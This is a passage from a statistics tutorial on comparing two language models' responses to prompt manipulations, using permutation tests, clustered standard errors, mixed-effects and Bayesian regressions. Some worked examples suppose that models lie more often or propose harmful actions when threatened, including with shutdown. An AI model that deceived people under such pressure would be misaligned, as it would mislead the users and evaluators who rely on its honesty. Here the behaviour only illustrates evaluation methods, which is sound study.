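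Six of the invented contrasts are not zero, so there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations of signs. The observed contrasts sum to 100 points, and if all six were positive they would sum to 130. Making a contrast of size c negative lowers the sum by 2c, so the sum is at least 100 only if the sizes of the negative contrasts total 15 or less. Five combinations meet this condition: one with no negatives, one where only the 5 is negative, and three where only one of the 15s is negative. By symmetry, another five give a sum of −100 or less, so the p-value is 10/64 = .156.

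The test assumes symmetry, meaning that if there is no difference on average, a contrast is as likely to take any value as its opposite. It does not require the contrasts to be normally distributed. Symmetry holds exactly if the two models are interchangeable, because swapping their labels reverses the sign of every contrast. It holds roughly if the manipulation has the same effect on both models in every scenario and only trial noise separates the contrasts from zero.

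The scenario-level test can fail when the true contrasts vary between scenarios. For example, model A might respond 40 points more strongly than model B in a fifth of all scenarios and 10 points less strongly in the rest, so that the mean difference is zero. About one in six sets of eight scenarios would then include none where A responds more strongly. With enough trials to remove most of the noise, all eight contrasts in such a set would lie near −10, and the sign-flip test would give p = .008. The t-test would also give a small p-value, because the eight contrasts contain no evidence of the missing scenarios. Both tests work well in this case when there are hundreds of scenarios.

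The number of scenarios also limits how small the p-value can be. The p-value is smallest when all the contrasts have the same sign. With n nonzero contrasts, this minimum is 2/2ⁿ, which is .0078 for eight contrasts, .031 for six and .0625 for five. A study with five scenarios therefore cannot reach the .05 threshold with this test, however large its effects or however many trials it runs.

### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

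The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* replaces the sizes of the contrasts with ranks. It usually drops the zeros and ranks the rest by absolute size, giving tied contrasts the average of their ranks. Here the 5 has rank 1, the three contrasts of size 15 share rank 3, the 35 has rank 5 and the 45 has rank 6. The only negative contrast, −15, has rank 3, while the ranks of the positive ones sum to 18. Of the 64 sign combinations, ten split the ranks at least this unevenly, so p is again .156. Many programs switch to a normal approximation when there are ties or zeros. On these data that gives .11, or .14 with a continuity correction, so with few scenarios it is better to request the exact version.

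The Wilcoxon test uses ranks, so a single extreme scenario affects it less than it affects the t-test. If the contrast in scenario 2 were 95 instead of 45, the mean would rise to 18.75 points, but the t-test's p-value would also rise, to about .16, because the standard deviation would grow proportionally more than the mean. The Wilcoxon result would not change, since the largest contrast would still have rank 6.

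However, the Wilcoxon test does not address the difference in differences directly. It also assumes symmetry, and when that assumption fails, adding scenarios does not help. In the example with a rare 40-point contrast and a common −10-point one, a Wilcoxon test on hundreds of scenarios would almost certainly indicate that model B is more responsive, although the mean difference is zero. That may be the right answer for someone who wants to know which model responds more in most scenarios, but it does not show which model responds more on average.

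### The bootstrap over scenarios

The *bootstrap* imitates repeating the study. A computer draws eight scenarios from the eight available, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn scenario keeps all four of its cells, which preserves the pairing. The computer records the mean contrast and repeats the process several thousand times. The range that holds the middle 95% of these means is a *percentile interval*.

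Eight scenarios give 8⁸ equally likely bootstrap draws, about 16.8 million, so the percentile interval can be computed exactly. It runs from 0.6 to 25.6 points and excludes zero, while the t-test interval runs from −4 to 29 and both permutation tests give p = .156. An analyst who used only the bootstrap would report a significant difference, but only narrowly, since 2.4% of the draws have a mean of zero or less and the cut-off is 2.5%. With 10,000 random draws, the lower end might be exactly zero instead.

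The bootstrap interval is too narrow for two reasons. Resampling treats the eight scenarios as the whole population, which makes the standard error 6.5 points instead of 6.9. The percentiles also extend only about two standard errors either side of the mean, whereas a t interval for eight observations extends 2.36 to allow for uncertainty in the standard error. If the contrasts are normally distributed, a nominal 95% percentile interval from eight scenarios contains the true value only about 89% of the time, so its false-positive rate is about 11%. With 50 scenarios, the coverage is about 94%.

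Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary when there are many questions, unless the sampling scheme or the estimate is complicated. The bootstrap is useful for quantities with no simple standard-error formula, but for a mean of eight contrasts, the t-test is the better default, with the exact sign-flip test as a check.

### Scenario families

When scenarios come in families, the analyst can average the contrasts within each family and apply the same tests to the averages. The four families in the previous section had averages of −5, 40, 15 and 0 points, which gave a standard error of 10.1 and a p-value of about .30. The sign-flip test now has only three nonzero values, so there are eight combinations of signs. Four of them give a mean at least as far from zero as the observed one, so p is .50. With four families, the smallest possible p-value for this test is .125, which occurs when all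 four averages are nonzero and have the same sign.

Averaging gives each family equal weight, however many scenarios it contains. To weight scenarios equally instead, the analyst can resample whole families, keeping all the scenarios in each family together. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) did this 10,000 times in *PRISM*, a study of whether altering a model's internal activations changes how often it proposes harmful actions. They also kept each family's translations and repeated replies together.

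Resampling families does not make up for having only a few of them. On the four invented families, the percentile bootstrap interval runs from −2.5 to 30 points, half as wide as the t interval of −20 to 45. Miller's clustered standard error for paired differences has a milder version of this problem. Its formula doesn't correct for a small number of clusters, so on these families it gives 8.75 points instead of the t-test's 10.1. Combined with the normal distribution, as it would be for a large benchmark, it gives a p-value of .15, half the t-test's.

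### The manipulation and its wording

All these tests compare outcomes under treatment and control, but they cannot show why the outcomes differ. Suppose an experimenter tests the effect of a threat by adding the same threatening sentence to every treatment prompt. The sentence adds a threat, but it also makes the prompt longer and puts particular words in a particular place. If model A tends to change its behaviour after any change to the prompt and model B does not, model A will appear more responsive to threats.

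In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) call such an edit a compound treatment, because it combines the factor of interest with the text that expresses it. To measure how much the text alone contributes, they compared targeted edits with paraphrases that should not change the answer. In one experiment, they used 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender was irrelevant to the diagnosis. They swapped the gender, or paraphrased one sentence to change a similar share of the text, and counted how often each edit changed the model's answer. The two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, were distilled from the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate it).

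| | Answers changed by gender swap | Answers changed by paraphrase | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.8 |
| 70B model | 7.4% | 6.0% | 1.4 |
| Gap between models (points) | 7.5 | 8.1 | −0.6 |

The 8B model is twice as sensitive to gender as the 70B model (first column), but it is also more than twice as sensitive to paraphrasing. After subtracting the sensitivity to paraphrasing, the remainder is slightly larger in the 70B model. That remainder is significant for the 70B model (p = .038) and not for the 8B model (p = .27), but a difference in significance between two separate tests does not show that the models differ. These p-values imply that the 0.6-point difference between the remainders is at most about 1.1 standard errors from zero, whatever the correlation between the models.

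These percentages count changes in either direction, but per-scenario effects have a sign, so arbitrary reactions to wording can cancel out only if the wording varies. When the experimenter writes the manipulation afresh for each scenario, quirks of phrasing push some contrasts up and others down. This variation adds to τ² and is included in the standard error. When the same sentence appears in every scenario, its quirks can push all the contrasts the same way. That shifts the mean without adding to the scatter, so the test cannot separate this shift from the manipulation's effect, and adding scenarios would shrink the standard error without removing the shift.

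### Paraphrase controls

One solution is to paraphrase the control prompt, so that it has been edited too. For rates, the manipulation's effect minus the paraphrase's effect is (treatment − original) − (paraphrase − original), which equals treatment − paraphrase. The analyst can therefore use the paraphrase as the control and calculate the contrasts as before.

A control paraphrase should change about as much text as the edit it is compared with, because larger changes alter more answers. When Yang and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answer whether patients could manage their condition at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the text altered 6% of its answers, while those that changed 60% altered 14%. Large edits are harder to match. In their medical experiments, 153 of 157 paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the target when the edit changed at most 5% of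 the text. When the edit changed more than 20%, only 43 of 196 did, and the rest changed too little.

For a manipulation that adds text, a neutral addition may be a more natural control. For example, a threat to shut the model down could be compared with a routine notice of similar length in the same position. Yang and colleagues also tried adding one fixed, irrelevant sentence. Rewriting patients' messages in uncertain or colourful language often changed the answers more than adding that sentence did. However, only the colourful version ever changed them significantly more than a matched paraphrase, and only in the smaller of two Llama models. Yang and colleagues attribute much of the discrepancy to the fixed sentence being a far smaller edit.

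Repeated sampling from the same prompt cannot replace a matched-paraphrase control. In the same experiments, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model produced more change than repeated sampling of an unedited prompt, but 12 of those 14 did not differ significantly from the matched paraphrase. Part of the drop from 14 to 2 may come from differences between the two tests, and Yang and colleagues do not try to separate the causes. A paraphrase can also alter the meaning slightly, which makes the control too strict, so a manipulation that fails to beat it may still have an effect of its own.

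### Several wordings per condition

The experimenter can also write several versions of each condition. *Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models protect users from online housing scams. It used 20 scenario families, each with a legitimate version and four kinds of scam, and every version was written in three styles: openly suspicious, neutral and reassuring. All five models received the same 300 fixed conversations. Style affected some models more than others, so a study that used only one style might have found different gaps between them.

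*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses six paraphrases of each question in two of its three test sets and treats the question as the independent unit, so 180 prompts count as 30 observations. It also includes a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same model and should find no difference. An experimenter can run the same test here by splitting model A's trials in two and treating the halves as different models. A clear difference between the halves would suggest a mistake in the analysis. But agreement between them does not show how much the true effects vary across scenarios and wordings, because both halves have the same true effect in each one.

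If each scenario has its own set of wordings, as in Kaplan's design, the analyst averages over them to get one contrast per scenario. But if the same few wordings recur in every scenario, averaging hides how much the result depends on them. Suppose three versions of a threat, each used in all eight scenarios, gave differences in differences of 25, 12.5 and 0 points. The mean is still 12.5, but any conclusion about threats in general is based on only three wordings. A t-test on those three numbers gives a p-value of about .23.

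An analyst who wants to generalise to new scenarios and new wordings has to account for variation in both at once. *A common mistake in psychology and psycholinguistic papers* (2021) reanalyses a reading experiment with a similar structure, in which many participants read many sentences. Averaging each participant's reading times over sentences removed the variation between sentences and gave a significant interaction between the type of sentence and the type of question that followed (p = .024). A regression that included variation across both participants and sentences showed no evidence of the particular interaction that the original claim depended on (p = .63).

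## Trial-level regression with an interaction term

A regression can compare the two models' responses to the manipulation without first averaging the trials into rates. It predicts each trial's outcome (1 if the behaviour occurred, 0 if it did not) from the model, the condition and the product of the two:

outcome = b₀ + b₁ × model + b₂ × condition + b₃ × (model × condition) + error

The product is the *interaction term*, and its coefficient b₃ estimates the difference in differences. The standard error of b₃ is harder to get right, because regression software treats every trial as independent unless the analyst specifies otherwise.

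### What the coefficients mean

The meaning of the coefficients depends on how the analyst turns "model" and "condition" into numbers. Under 0/1 coding, model B and control are 0, while model A and treatment are 1. Centred coding replaces 0 with −½ and 1 with ½. The table gives both versions for the invented dataset.

| Coefficient | Meaning under 0/1 coding | Value | Meaning under centred coding | Value |
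|---|---|---|---|---|
| b₀ | Model B's control rate | .40 | Mean of the four rates | .481 |
| b₁ | Gap between the models under control | 0 | Gap averaged over both conditions | .0625 |
| b₂ | Effect on model B | .10 | Effect averaged over both models | .1625 |
| b₃ | Difference in differences | .125 | Difference in differences | .125 |

The four coefficients fit the four mean rates exactly, so b₃ must be .125 in both versions. The other coefficients change, and b₂ is the one most often misread. Under 0/1 coding, b₂ is the manipulation's effect on model B alone, so a large p-value for "condition" does not mean that the manipulation had no effect overall. Some programs code the groups as −1 and 1 instead, which makes the product coefficient a quarter of the difference in differences (.031 here) but leaves its p-value unchanged.

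This is a linear regression on a yes-or-no outcome, so its coefficients are differences in rates. Logistic regression is more common for such outcomes, but it measures effects in log-odds, and its interaction coefficient can even have the opposite sign from the linear regression's.

### Clustering by scenario

The simplest way to account for the scenarios is to keep the same regression and cluster its standard errors by scenario. With equal cells, the clustered variance of b₃ reduces to the sum of the squared deviations of the contrasts from their mean, divided by S². For the invented data that is 2,700/64, so the standard error is 6.5 points.

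The scenario-level test gave 6.9 points because it divides by S(S − 1), while the clustered variance divides by S². Multiplying the clustered variance by S/(S − 1) removes this discrepancy. The remaining difference is the choice of reference distribution, which matters a good deal on the same eight scenarios.

| Small-sample correction | Reference distribution | Standard error (points) | p | False positives at the .05 level |
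|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Normal | 6.5 | .054 | 11% |
| S/(S − 1) | Normal | 6.9 | .072 | 9% |
| S/(S − 1) | t, 7 degrees of freedom | 6.9 | .115 | 5% |

The last column assumes normally distributed contrasts.

An analyst can easily end up in the first or second row without choosing it. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, found that the statistics package Stata used the t distribution after one of its linear regression commands and the normal distribution after another. It also used the normal distribution after logistic regression. Switching commands could therefore lower the p-value on the same data.

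### Remedies for few clusters

The theory behind clustered standard errors assumes many clusters. With few clusters, the residuals are systematically too small because the regression has partly fitted the noise, and the variance estimate is also uncertain. Cameron and Miller regard the scaling correction and the t distribution as a minimum and warn that tests usually still reject too often. They report simulations of tests that used the normal cut-off of 1.96 and should have rejected a true null hypothesis 5% of the time.

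| Clusters | False positives, standard clustered error | False positives, bias-corrected error (CR3) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| 20 | 8.1% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 11.8% | 9.2% |
| 5 | 20.8% | 13.8% |

"Few" clusters has no fixed threshold. It may mean fewer than 20 or fewer than 50, and the threshold is higher if the clusters differ in size. Cameron and Miller (2022) therefore warn in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that the "few clusters" problem can occur even with many clusters. In one simulation with ten clusters, the false-positive rate was about 12% when all were the same size and 18% when half were five times as large as the others. A study of wages in 211 industries of very unequal size had only 19 effective clusters by one measure.

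*Bias-reduced* standard errors enlarge each cluster's residuals according to how strongly that cluster influences the fit. The two common versions are CR2 and CR3. They work best with a t distribution whose degrees of freedom are calculated from the design, because the degrees of freedom can fall well below the number of clusters when a few clusters dominate. In the invented data every scenario has the same influence, so CR2 and CR3 both give a standard error of 6.9 points, the degrees of freedom are 7, and p is again .115. The corrections start to matter when refusals or unreadable replies leave some scenarios with far fewer trials than others.

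The *wild cluster bootstrap* replaces the t distribution with one built from the data. The analyst fits the regression without the product term, which assumes that the manipulation affects both models equally, and keeps the residuals. For each scenario, the analyst then flips the signs of all its residuals with probability one half. Adding the residuals back to the fitted values creates an artificial dataset, and the analyst refits the full regression to it and records the product term's t statistic. After repeating this many times, the analyst calculates the p-value as the share of artificial datasets with a t statistic at least as far from zero as the real one.

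With equal cells, flipping the signs of a scenario's residuals flips the sign of its contrast, so this procedure is equivalent to the sign-flip test. On the invented data it gives the same p-value, .156, if ties count. Of the 64 sign combinations, four give a mean further from zero than the observed one, and another six tie with it. A program that doesn't count ties would report .0625. Cameron and Miller discuss how few results are possible with so few clusters. For fewer than ten clusters, they recommend multiplying each cluster's residuals by one of six values instead of −1 or 1, which gives many more possible results.

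Resampling whole scenarios with replacement (*pairs* resampling) is less dependable. In simulations that Cameron and Miller describe, it did not eliminate the excess of false positives. They also warn that a resample with hardly any variation in treatment can have a standard error at or near zero. Each scenario here includes both conditions, so treatment always varies, but a rare outcome causes similar trouble. Suppose the behaviour occurs in only two of the eight scenarios. A tenth of all resamples will contain neither of them, so every contrast is zero and the t statistic is undefined. In a logistic regression, a coefficient goes toward infinity if one condition shows no behaviour at all in a resample. Programs may drop such resamples without a warning, and those that remain are no longer a fair sample. The wild bootstrap avoids the undefined results, but it still has only two nonzero contrasts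 to work with, so its two-sign version can never give a p-value below .5.

Cameron and Miller also cover a method that estimates the effect separately in each cluster and runs a t-test on the estimates. In this design, that is the scenario-level test. It can be used when clusters differ in precision, and it tends to give too few false positives rather than too many, as long as each cluster's estimate is roughly normally distributed around the same true value. If the true contrasts vary between clusters, they must also be roughly normally distributed.

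Eight scenarios are a small sample, whatever correction is used. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduced *evalstats*, a Python package for small evaluations that does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo describes that cut-off as only loosely based on simulations, but the invented dataset is well below it.

### Random intercepts and random slopes

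A *mixed-effects regression* includes the variation between scenarios in the regression itself, instead of correcting the standard error afterwards. A *random intercept* gives each scenario its own overall level of the behaviour, drawn from a normal distribution whose variance the program estimates. *Random slopes* do the same for effects, and here there are three possible ones:

- a slope for condition, which lets the manipulation's average effect on the two models vary between scenarios;
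- a slope for model, which lets the overall gap between the models vary;
- a slope for the product, which lets the interaction contrast itself vary. Its variance is τ².

Many published analyses use only random intercepts. An intercept raises or lowers all four of a scenario's cells together, so it cancels out of the contrast. The regression therefore assumes that the true contrast is the same in every scenario and that any remaining scatter comes from the individual trials. The next table shows how that assumption affects the standard error of the 12.5-point difference. The regressions are linear, with centred coding and uncorrelated random terms.

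| Random terms for scenario | Standard error at k = 20 (points) | Standard error at k = 100 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (pooled trials) | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| Intercept | 7.3 | 3.2 |
| Intercept and slope for condition | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Intercept and all three slopes | 7.2 | 6.9 |

At 100 trials per cell, adding a random intercept for scenario understates the standard error slightly more than pooling does. The intercept removes the differences in level between scenarios, which had inflated the pooled standard error, but still leaves out τ². The p-value is about .0001, compared with .115 in the scenario-level test. Adding a random slope for condition does not help either, because the manipulation's average effect also cancels when one model's effect is subtracted from the other's. Only a random slope for the product of model and condition brings the standard error back to 6.9 points.

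*Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Dale Barr and colleagues, 2013) recommends including every random slope that the design allows, because regressions with random intercepts alone gave too many false positives in the paper's simulations. Barr applied this rule to interactions in a separate paper that year, concluding that the test of an interaction between two factors needs a random slope for that interaction if each scenario appears in every combination of the factors.

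A tutorial on the website for the tidyverse, a collection of R packages, leaves out the slope, which would let the gap between models vary by question. The tutorial compares three language models on 25 programming questions, with a random intercept for each question. The p-value for any difference between the models drops from .861 to .273 when the analysis uses three replies per question instead of one. Part of the drop comes from larger estimated differences. But without the slope, the regression treats the extra replies as if they were evidence about new questions as well as these 25.

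In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six language models judge moral dilemmas either alone or after a discussion among copies of the same model. Discussion made the models more willing to accept harm to one person for the benefit of many, with an estimate 6.8 standard errors from zero. The regression had a random intercept for each dilemma and a random slope for repetition, but no random slope for discussion, so its standard error was calculated as if discussion had the same effect in every dilemma. The slope for discussion is needed because the effect seems to vary. Another of their analyses found a clear shift in dilemmas where the harm is direct and personal, and no significant change in the rest. The overall shift may well still be there with the slope included, but 6.8 overstates the strength of the evidence that it would generalize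 to new dilemmas.

### When the program cannot estimate a slope

In the last row of the table, at 20 trials per cell, the full regression gives 7.2 points instead of 6.9 because the program's estimate of τ² is exactly zero. The observed contrasts vary slightly less than expected from trial noise alone. A variance cannot be negative, so the estimate stops at zero and the product slope drops out. This is called a *singular fit*. The regression then calculates its standard error from all 640 trials, with over 600 degrees of freedom instead of 7, and p is .084.

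An estimate of zero for τ, the standard deviation of the true contrasts across scenarios, is weak evidence that the contrasts do not vary. With eight scenarios and 20 trials per cell, a rough 95% interval for τ runs from 0 to about 35 points. If τ were 35 points, the standard error of the mean contrast would be about 14 points, twice the regression's standard error.

The full structure is also hard to fit. An intercept and three slopes have four variances and six correlations, so the program has to estimate ten quantities from eight scenarios. It often cannot find a stable solution and reports that it failed to *converge*. Logistic versions with rare outcomes are even less stable, and Arawjo gives the difficulty of fitting such regressions to small samples as one reason for building a dedicated tool.

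Hannes Matuschek and colleagues argued in *Balancing Type I error and power in linear mixed models* (2017) that always including every random slope reduces statistical power when the true variation in a slope is small. They proposed keeping only the random terms that the data support. This is reasonable for an experiment with many scenarios. With eight scenarios, the data can seldom show that τ² is above zero even when τ² is large, so such a rule will often drop the slope that the test depends on.

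The two positions are easier to reconcile for a single planned test. If the regression does not converge, the analyst can first remove the correlations between the random terms, then the slope for model or condition, and keep the slope for their product. In a balanced linear regression with centred coding, the slopes for model and condition hardly affect the standard error of b₃. This is not true under 0/1 coding, because an uncorrelated product slope then adds variation only to model A's treatment cells. If the estimate of τ² is zero, the scenario-level t-test is safer to report because it uses the observed variation in the contrasts, whatever its source.

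### Two models, or a sample of models

Unlike the scenarios, models A and B are usually not a sample. A developer who compares a new model with an old one wants to know about only those two, so model is a fixed factor.

Treating model as a random effect would not work with two models, because the regression would have to estimate the variance between models from two values. A 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from two values extends from less than half the estimate to about 32 times the estimate. *Towards Robust Comparisons of NLP Models* (Sanchez Carmona, Jiang and Dong, 2025) treated model as random with four language models for biomedical text, each fine-tuned many times on 13 datasets. The paper says its method is better suited to comparing several models because it has to estimate variances. Even with four models and 5,154 test scores, the interval extends to nearly four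 times the estimate.

A comparison of two models cannot support a claim about kinds of model, such as "models trained to reason step by step respond more strongly to threats", because that claim covers models the study did not test. If model A is a reasoning model and model B is not, the study has only one model of each kind. Hundreds of scenarios could establish that A and B differ without showing that their training is the reason. A claim about kinds of model needs many models of each kind, and the regression needs a random intercept for model and a random slope for condition by model. Two closely related models, such as two sizes from one family, provide less evidence than two independent ones.

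Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) used a sample of this sort in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*. They asked 25 language models and 313 people what follows from sentences such as "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven". In control items the context determined the answer, while experimental items required an inference about what the speaker meant. The language models did about as well as people on the control items and much worse on the experimental ones. The interaction was 3.19 on the log-odds scale, nearly 26 standard errors from zero.

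That regression had random intercepts for respondents and items but no random slopes, so it assumes that, apart from differences in overall accuracy, the experimental items were equally hard for all 25 models. A later analysis of the language models alone shows how much they can differ. Llama 3.3 was right on 97% of one type of experimental item and 17% of the other, while Falcon 7B was right on 6% and 47%. Suppose the drop from control to experimental items varied among the models with a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale. That variation alone would give a standard error of 0.4. The interaction would then be about eight standard errors from zero, which would still support the conclusion, though much less strongly than the regression did.

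Morosi and colleagues also tested whether accuracy depended on whether a model was open or closed, on its architecture, or on whether it was trained for reasoning. None of these factors improved the regression's fit. But 25 such varied models are too few to rule out a moderate difference between types of model. For example, closed models were right in 67% of trials and open models in 63%.

### Bayesian hierarchical regressions

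A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, a distribution describing which values of an unknown quantity are plausible before seeing the data. It combines the prior with the data to give a *posterior*, which describes which values are plausible afterwards. A *hierarchical* Bayesian regression has the same intercepts and slopes as a mixed-effects one, but it uses a range of values for τ instead of a single estimate. This avoids the singular fit because the other plausible values of τ are kept even when zero fits best.

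The cost is that the prior matters when scenarios are few. At 20 trials per cell, the probability that model A responds more strongly on average depends on τ as follows, if all values of the mean difference were equally plausible beforehand:

| Assumed τ (points) | Standard error (points) | Probability that A responds more strongly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 96% |
| 15 | 8.8 | 92% |
| 35 | 14.2 | 81% |

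The regression averages over possible values of τ, giving more weight to those that fit both the prior and the data. Eight noisy contrasts do little to narrow that range, so an analyst should report the prior for τ and check how much the result changes under another reasonable prior. The choice of prior would matter much less with 50 scenarios.

A hierarchical regression also improves the estimates for individual scenarios by pulling them toward the mean, more strongly when they are noisy. At 100 trials per cell, with τ estimated at about 17 points, scenario 2's contrast would shrink from 45 points to about 38. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues report in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) that analysing many datasets together this way reduces the estimation error for each one. Their method compares two classifiers (programs that sort items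 into categories) and gives the probability that the difference between them is too small to matter in practice, which a p-value cannot give.

Developers and governments have begun to use these regressions for evaluations. Google's *LearnLM* (2024) used them to compare AI tutors, because each participant had tried each tutor several times and each expert had made several assessments. HiBayES, a framework that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, applies hierarchical Bayesian regressions to AI evaluations, including ones with few data points. A Bayesian regression also needs a random slope for the product. Without one, it assumes that the contrast is the same in every scenario, so its posterior will be too narrow.

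### One regression for several models

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) connects the regression approach with the standard errors that Miller recommended for benchmarks. It uses a regression in which a model's score on a question is the sum of the model's average, a random term for the question, and noise. With two models, the regression's F statistic is the square of the t statistic from a paired t-test, so the two tests give exactly the same result.

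The result also applies to manipulations, which Mandujano Reyes did not study, if per-scenario effects replace the scores. For the invented data, F is 3.24 with 1 and 7 degrees of freedom, the square of the scenario-level test's 1.80, so p is again .115. With more than two models, the same F test checks whether the manipulation affected them all equally. Starting with this single test is useful because the number of pairs grows quickly as models are added. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models, which form six pairs. Testing every pair at the .05 level produced at least one false positive in 19% of the simulations, while the single F test produced one in 5%. For three or more models, the F test also assumes that the differences between models are equally variable for every pair. If they are not, the analyst needs a correction or separate tests for each pair, adjusted for the number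 of tests.

The second part of the result covers questions grouped into clusters, for example by subject. Mandujano Reyes adds a random intercept for each cluster and states that the regression then matches Miller's clustered standard error, provided that the questions within a cluster are interchangeable. The derivation holds for one model's average score. It does not extend to the gap between two models, because both models share the cluster's intercept and it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Miller's formula allows the gap to vary between clusters, so the regression would need a random slope for model by cluster to match it. The same applies to scenario families in the present design. A random intercept for each family does not correct the standard error of b₃, so the regression needs a random slope for the product term by family.

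Mandujano Reyes found a related problem in real data from six small models answering 1,497 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The first regression had a random intercept for subject but none for the individual question. Its standard error for the gap between two models was 1.57 points, because it didn't account for both models answering the same questions. Adding a random intercept for question reduced the standard error to 1.30, close to the paired test's 1.28. Omitting this intercept made the standard error too large, whereas omitting the product slope makes it too small. A quick check for either error is to compare the regression's standard error with the one calculated directly from the paired differences or contrasts.

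### When the regression is worth using

Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises researchers to aggregate when the question concerns a summary of each cluster, and otherwise to use a multilevel regression or clustered standard errors. The difference in differences is such a summary, so a trial-level regression adds little when there are two models, one grader and nearly equal cells, but several common complications make it more useful.

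A regression can correct for unequal cells, but it does not do so automatically. In the earlier example of scenarios X and Y, pooling produced a false difference of 20 points. The basic regression gives the same 20 points, and so does one with an intercept for each scenario. The false difference disappears only when the regression lets the manipulation's effect vary by scenario. With fixed terms for scenario and for scenario by condition, b₃ is exactly zero. Such a regression also gives more weight to scenarios with more trials in all four cells, which makes the estimate more precise when trial noise dominates. But if the true contrasts vary across scenarios, it estimates a weighted average, and the analyst may prefer to count every scenario equally.

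Adding scenario length as a covariate without interactions leaves b₃ unchanged in a balanced design, because length is the same in all four cells. Testing whether the gap between the models grows with the severity of a threat requires a term for the product of model, condition and severity. A researcher with equal cells could answer that question just as well by plotting the contrasts against severity. Adjusting for covariates that vary from trial to trial, such as the date of the query, requires trial-level data. Reply length is a poor covariate because the manipulation may have changed it, so adjusting for it could remove part of the effect under study.

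Trials marked by the same grader resemble one another, as the tidyverse tutorial notes. If every grader marked every trial, averaging each trial's marks before fitting the regression is enough for a claim about those graders. If different graders marked different trials, the regression can separate a grader's strictness from the models' behaviour, as long as each grader marked trials from all four combinations of model and condition. Two or three graders are too few to treat as a random sample, so the regression includes them as fixed terms.

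Lin asks analysts to report the number of clusters and the intraclass correlation, whichever form they choose. For an interaction, readers also need the complete list of random terms, the reference distribution used to compute the p-value, and any warning of a singular fit. "We used a mixed-effects regression" could describe either of two rows in the earlier table, with p-values of .0001 and .115.

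## How the outcome scale and the grader can create or hide a difference

A statistically sound test can still be misleading if the outcome scale doesn't suit the question or the grader makes more mistakes with one model than the other. Suppose a threat raises the rate of lying from 50% to 70% in model A and from 2% to 10% in model B. The threat affected model A more if we measure the change in percentage points (20 versus 8), but it affected model B more if we measure the ratio of the two rates (5 versus 1.4).

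| Measure of the effect | Model A | Model B | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in rates (points) | 20 | 8 | A |
| Difference in log-odds | 0.85 | 1.69 | B |
| Rate of lying, treatment ÷ control | 1.4 | 5.0 | B |
| Rate of not lying, treatment ÷ control | 0.60 | 0.92 | A |

All four rows describe the same rates correctly, so collecting more data would make their disagreement more precise but would not resolve it. The log-odds of a rate p, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), are 0 at 50% and change faster as the rate approaches 0% or 100%. The step from 2% to 10% is therefore large on that scale, and model B's effect is exactly twice model A's.

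### Removable interactions

Loftus (1978) raised this problem for memory research in *On interpretation of interactions*. Psychologists measured the share of items people recalled, but wanted to know how much information those people had retained. Often the psychologists could assume only that more information meant better recall. Loftus took one set of hypothetical recall rates, in which forgetting looked faster in one condition than in the other, and converted them to amounts of information using four different curves. The difference remained with two of the curves, vanished with the third, and reversed with the fourth.

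*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an everyday example. On a 100 km trip, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14. The two changes are the same size when measured in speed but different sizes when measured in travel time.

An interaction is *removable* if some order-preserving change of scale makes the two effects equal, and a *crossover* if no such change can. In this design, a crossover can arise when the manipulation raises one model's rate and lowers the other's, or when the models swap places, with model A lower than model B under control and higher under treatment.

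When both models' rates move in the same direction, the quickest check is whether one model's change lies inside the other's. If model A goes from 30% to 70% and model B from 40% to 50%, A's range contains B's, so A's effect is larger on every increasing scale. If A instead goes from 50% to 70% and B from 2% to 10%, the ranges do not overlap, so stretching the low end of the scale can make B's effect larger than A's by any amount.

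The invented dataset passes this check well. Six of its eight scenarios have a nonzero contrast, and the sign would be the same on any increasing scale in all of them except scenario 3, where model A goes from .30 to .45 and model B from .35 to .65. The sign of the mean contrast would also be the same on any increasing scale. This is because, at every level between .10 and .80, the number of scenarios in which the rate rises past that level, minus the number in which it falls past it, is higher for model A than for model B. In log-odds, the mean contrast is 0.61 with a p-value of about .10, close to the .115 for points. The scale matters little here because the models' control rates differ by at most 5 points in each scenario.

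Most published interactions are less secure than a clear crossover. Wagenmakers and colleagues classified the 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and found only four clear crossovers. They also showed psychology students and professors an example of each kind of interaction. Only four of the 100 respondents recognised that a change of scale could remove one of them.

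Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, argue that the smallest effect in a two-by-two analysis of variance is always uninterpretable. Here the smallest effect is the interaction, which is half the difference in differences (6 points). The average effect of the manipulation is 14 points, and the average gap between the models is 54 points.

Claiming a crossover, where the manipulation has opposite effects on the two models, takes more evidence than claiming a difference in points. Hudson and Shojaie (2020), in *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions*, describe the standard test for a crossover, which Gail and Simon published in 1985. For two independent estimates, it requires one to be significantly positive and the other significantly negative, each in a one-sided test. In the earlier example of effects of +15 and −15 points, the difference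 was significant (p of about .03), but the Gail–Simon test gives p of about .07. The example therefore provides decent evidence that the models respond differently but weaker evidence that they respond in opposite directions.

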